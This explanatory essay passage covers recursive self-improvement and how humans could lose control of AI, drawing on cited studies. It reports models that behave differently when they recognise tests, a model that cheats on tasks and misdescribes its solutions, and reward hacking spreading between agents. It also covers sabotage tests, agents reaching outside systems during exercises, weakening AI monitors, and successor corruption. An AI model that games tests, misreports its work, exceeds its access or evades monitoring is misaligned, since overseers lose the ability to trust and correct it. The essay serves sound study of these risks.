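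Corrections work best when the problem is easy to see. People noticed "delve" and joked about it, but almost nobody in the picture game noticed that the chatbot had changed their vocabulary. Experience with AI may not help, since the incentives study found that more experienced users stayed closer to the AI's suggestions. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people's work can remain more alike even after they stop using AI. Its own experiments suggest that work stays more varied when people use AI systems that differ from one another, and when they interact with them in smaller steps.

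## From faster progress to loss of human control

Strictly speaking, "runaway" describes only the speed of AI progress. Progress could keep accelerating while people still decided which models to train, what to use them for and when to stop. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, makes this distinction, writing that full RSI isn't dangerous by itself and that what safety researchers fear is full RSI without human control.

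The argument that faster progress leads to loss of control assumes that some models will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It also assumes that people will miss the fault, or fail to act on it, until the models are too capable to correct. Chan and colleagues and Ord describe several ways in which acceleration could make this more likely, each of which needs its own evidence.

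### Less time to find and fix faults

Ord worries mainly because he expects RSI to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand and respond. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its primer that capabilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards.

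Outside testing is already slow compared with AI development. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If AI progress were ten times faster, more than two years of progress at today's rate would happen in that time, and the finished report would describe models the company had long since replaced.

Some defences can't keep up because they depend on physical work. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, ship them and inject them one at a time. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, so defenders may keep up better there, although organisations are often slow to install fixes.

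AI could speed up safety research too, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Agents already beat people in Anthropic's weak-supervision project, but results on that problem could be scored. It is much harder to score whether a model has hidden goals. A company would also have to trust agents to do the research meant to find out whether it can trust them.

A company could finish each model faster and still spend as much time testing it. The step from faster research to less testing therefore depends on another claim, that companies are under pressure not to wait.

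### Fewer people who can check the work

Experts who met at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025 expected people to check AI's research less closely, although in principle they could check it as closely as they liked. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), notes that researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce. Automated research would probably leave fewer results in a form people can read, and less time to read them.

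Chan and colleagues add that people could lose the expertise as well as the opportunity. Someone who has only read agents' summaries is less able to recognise a strange training run than a researcher who has repaired dozens, and a company that suddenly needs that experience can't rebuild it in a week. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to move in this direction, with people eventually doing little more than reading the results of experiments and reviewing reports.

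Companies partly make up for this by using AI to monitor AI. Usually one model reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

Tests before release have a similar problem, because models often recognise them. In 96% of cases in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and Anthropic asks Claude to do so in its written principles for the model.

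In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses results that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal workings during tests. In 43% of the test records for Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected awareness of the test to a choice that Mythos made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour or by how much, so outsiders can't tell how far to discount the results.

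A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

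This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a wider set of such tasks. But closer inspection showed that it had misdescribed some of its solutions, and it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method. A company that tested the model only on obvious traps would have overestimated its honesty.

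The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, concludes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before release remain necessary but can't be the main safeguard. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly renewing their authorisation. Those measures take time and people, and a company whose AI progress was accelerating would have less of both.

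### Faults passed to the next model

An AI that does more of the work on its successor has more influence over what that successor becomes. An ordinary fault in a model affects only that model's own work, but one that reaches the next model's training data, code or grading can affect every model after it. Ord considers a case in which a single misaligned AI deliberately corrupts all later ones.

Models already inherit traits from other models by accident, as ChatGPT's goblins and the experiments on subliminal learning showed. Deliberately corrupting a successor is much harder, because a model would need a lasting goal of its own, a way to build that goal into the successor, and enough skill to get the change past every human and automated reviewer.

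In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage. The result is encouraging, but the models included Claude Opus 4.5, which is now about a year old. AISI also points out that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and the test might not catch that.

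Bad behaviour can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on shared problems and could see a record of their teammates' submissions, some of which cheated the automatic check.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, with an empty record | 33% |
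| After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| On a new problem, after seeing only an empty record earlier | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, without one | 2% |

The rows come from different experiments, so only some are directly comparable. The 70% and 32% are the most worrying pair because they show that the habit carried over to a problem where no teammate had cheated yet. In another experiment, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so catching a cheat is not enough if other agents can still see it.

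An agent that copies an accepted cheat may have concluded only that its team allows cheating, which is very different from having a hidden goal. The experiments also didn't train any new models, but AI companies do train models on records of agents' work. If accepted cheats got into those records, the next model could learn a habit that began in one team.

### Larger steps between models

People have learned a lot about AI from faults in moderately capable models, such as the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users. Ord fears that larger jumps in capability between releases would remove such opportunities, because the first model to show a serious fault might already be capable enough for that fault to cause great harm.

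By Anthropic's figures, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months. If a company releases a model every four months, each can complete tasks about twice as long as the last. If progress were ten times faster and the release schedule stayed the same, each new model would be ten doublings ahead. The public would go from a model that can do an hour's work to one that can do roughly half a year's.

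A company could avoid this by releasing models more often, but it might prefer to keep them to itself. The resulting danger, which Toner and colleagues describe as "strategic surprise", is that AI research could speed up enormously inside a company with few visible effects until its systems began to act outside it. Only a small group inside the company would see the intermediate models, and that group would have strong commercial reasons to continue.

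### Pressure not to slow down

Acceleration makes a small lead matter more. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If progress becomes ten times as fast, that lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, and Chan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. A modest military lead, for example in cyber operations, could become decisive, and rivals might be tempted to act before that happened.

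Toner and colleagues expect companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike the consequences. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

Developers can resist the pressure, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its training in July 2026. But that pause lasted only two weeks, and it would be harder to pause for much longer while a rival continued.

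### Computing power, narrow skills and slow deployment

Even a very capable AI needs chips, and people own the data centres. They can cut off a model's access or turn off the power, but this only helps if they realise in time that they need to, and if the model isn't running anywhere else. Chan and colleagues worry about systems that keep operating outside their developers' computers. During tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems that were not part of the exercise.

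The gains might also stay narrow, though participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about this. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought that each new field would require costly data and slow trial and error, so a company could automate its own research and still have an AI that was poor at running a factory or persuading voters. According to Toner and colleagues, it would help settle the question to know how much data a new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job and how well skills learned in simulation work in reality.

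If AI improved mainly at AI research, some dangers would be less likely, especially those that require AI to manage an economy or an army. The risk of a system escaping its developers' control would fall less, because AI research involves programming and managing computers, and those skills are also useful for breaking into them.

Deployment also takes time. Chan and colleagues write that scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation could keep even superhuman AI from transforming technology quickly. That delay could give governments time to respond, though it would not slow the research inside AI companies.

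These replies suggest that a sudden loss of control would be harder to bring about, but none of them shows how people would regain their understanding of what the AI is doing. The extra time helps most if people use it to check the AI's work.

### Losing influence without an explosion

People could also lose control slowly, without any runaway or secret project. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, also worked on the interview study with Field.

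The argument starts with why large institutions serve people at all. Voting and laws are part of the explanation, but institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture lasts only if people pass it on. This dependence gives ordinary people leverage, because they can strike, emigrate, refuse orders or stop buying.

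If AI can do the work better and more cheaply than people, each institution has a reason to replace them, and each replacement can look sensible on its own. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies rather than from wages has less need to keep workers content. Countries that live off oil revenue are a partial precedent. The losses also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to pass laws that would protect their economic position. People could lose influence over culture too if AI produced most of what they read and watched.

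In this account, humans can lose control without any AI deceiving anyone or seizing power. r doesn't have to be above 1 either, since models only have to become good enough and cheap enough to replace people, however long that takes. Many proposed safeguards against a runaway would not prevent this. For example, testing whether models disobey instructions might not reveal a problem, because every model could be doing what its owner asked.

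The slow pace is also the best reason to doubt the conclusion. People would have years or decades to notice the problem, and could tax AI companies, share their ownership or reserve certain decisions for humans. People in democracies could still vote, and AI might help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues think that competition between companies and between states would make such measures hard to maintain. That claim is more about politics than AI, and there is little direct evidence for it yet.

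The fast and slow routes could combine. Chan and colleagues note that automating a state's main functions could let a leader take or keep power with the cooperation of fewer people. An intelligence explosion would make this happen sooner and leave less time to design new checks.

### Who expects what

Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They most often mentioned progress accelerating out of public view and the concentration of power. Researchers at leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did.

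The sample was not representative. The researchers invited 182 people, finding some participants through their papers on self-improvement and others through recommendations and personal contacts. People who thought the subject was nonsense may well have declined. The 20 out of 25 result therefore shows that serious researchers hold this view, but doesn't measure what share of the field does.

The CSET workshop brought together people from AI companies, universities, government and civil society. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that preparation should begin, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was. One group expected rapid progress to superhuman AI. Another expected a plateau, with AI still worse than people in some important areas. A third possibility was an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do,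 so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

Toner and colleagues observe that each side in this dispute can explain away evidence against it. If AI fails at a task, people who expect rapid progress can blame poor tools that someone will soon improve. If AI succeeds, people who expect a plateau can say that the task was unusually easy to specify and check. The two sides may therefore keep disagreeing, even as new data comes in, until the outcome is clear.

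More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a public statement on the issue in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. His forecast is for automation, not for a runaway, still less for a loss of human control. METR (2026) thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research, but is uncertain.

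Clark also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion but is probably getting close.

Critics see a conflict of interest in such warnings. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that when METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may well pay more for a company that seems close to an intelligence explosion. This incentive is a good reason to demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but it doesn't explain why people with no shares to sell reach similar conclusions.

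### How outsiders could notice a runaway

Most of the early signs would appear inside AI companies, which use their best models themselves before releasing them. Toner and colleagues therefore propose that companies report several kinds of information, and Chan and colleagues would consider making standard reports compulsory. Some of the proposed indicators are more revealing than others:

| Indicator | What a change could mean | Why it could mislead |
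|---|---|---|
| Share of experimental compute used for experiments that AI designed | Managers trust AI to choose research | The experiments may be cheap variations on a person's idea |
| How often people review or correct AI's work | Human oversight is shrinking | Fewer corrections may only mean better work |
| New kinds of work for human researchers | People are still needed if new work keeps appearing | The work may disappear with the next model |
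| Gap between internal and public models | Progress is happening out of sight | A company may hold a model back for safety |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed training loss | Algorithms are improving faster | The measure omits later stages of training |

Toner and colleagues also describe a ladder of research skills that rises from engineering to running experiments, then having ideas, and finally setting the direction of research. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Clear evidence about those skills might therefore appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next.

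No single indicator would be enough, but a rapid fall in human review alongside faster algorithmic progress and a widening gap between internal and public models would be much harder to dismiss. Reports of generation times would help too. Chan and colleagues also want reports of how companies decide to give AI more responsibility, and of incidents involving internal systems. We can learn more about control from these reports than from any measure of speed.

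### Company thresholds

Leading developers have promised to act when their models reach certain levels of research ability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose safety policies cover the risk from AI that improves AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 shows how such a threshold can work. A model would reach the "High" level if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The "Critical" level was full RSI. The sign of it would be either an AI agent better than any human research scientist, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

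The measure of speed would give a late warning. OpenAI gives about four weeks as an example of a fifth of the usual time, so three months at that pace would already have produced three generations of models. The measure of ability could give an earlier warning, but someone has to judge whether an agent has reached the required level, and the tests for such abilities are becoming less useful. METR already thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models have passed that company's early warning threshold.

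A company also sets its own threshold, decides whether its models have crossed it, and can change the policy later. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that independent auditors evaluate models before companies use them internally, or even work inside the companies. The United States already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants.

### Speed limits, pauses and bans

Ord lists increasingly severe restrictions: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a limit on how much capabilities may increase each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some approaches to RSI. The monthly limit most directly addresses the shortage of time for testing. But it would require an agreed measure of capability, and companies would have a reason to make their models look weaker on that measure.

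A pause by one company may only let its rivals catch up, so an effective pause would probably have to include all the leading companies, and each would want proof that the others had stopped. Chan and colleagues call for governments to develop tools for verifying such agreements, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Verifying a pause in research is harder than checking for new construction, because a software runaway can use existing chips, and a data centre full of automated researchers may look much like one answering customers' questions from the outside. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing without exposing every company's secrets.

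Controls could also do harm by delaying medical advances, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027, but neither ban is law.

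The narrower ban would have to define what it forbids. AI already writes most of the code at some companies, so a ban on any use of AI to improve AI would stop much of the industry's ordinary work. A ban on full RSI alone would apply only after people were no longer involved in development. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true RSI and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

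Requiring human approval is one possible dividing line. Field and colleagues quote a consensus statement from Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval", but this leaves open what counts as approval. In the AIDE² experiment, people started a run in which an agent proposed 99 rewrites. A law could treat starting the run as approval for everything that followed, or it could require someone to approve each rewrite that the system kept. The second rule would keep people better informed but remove much of the speed that makes automation attractive. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split over whether legal red lines were a good idea, but almost all of them favoured more transparency.
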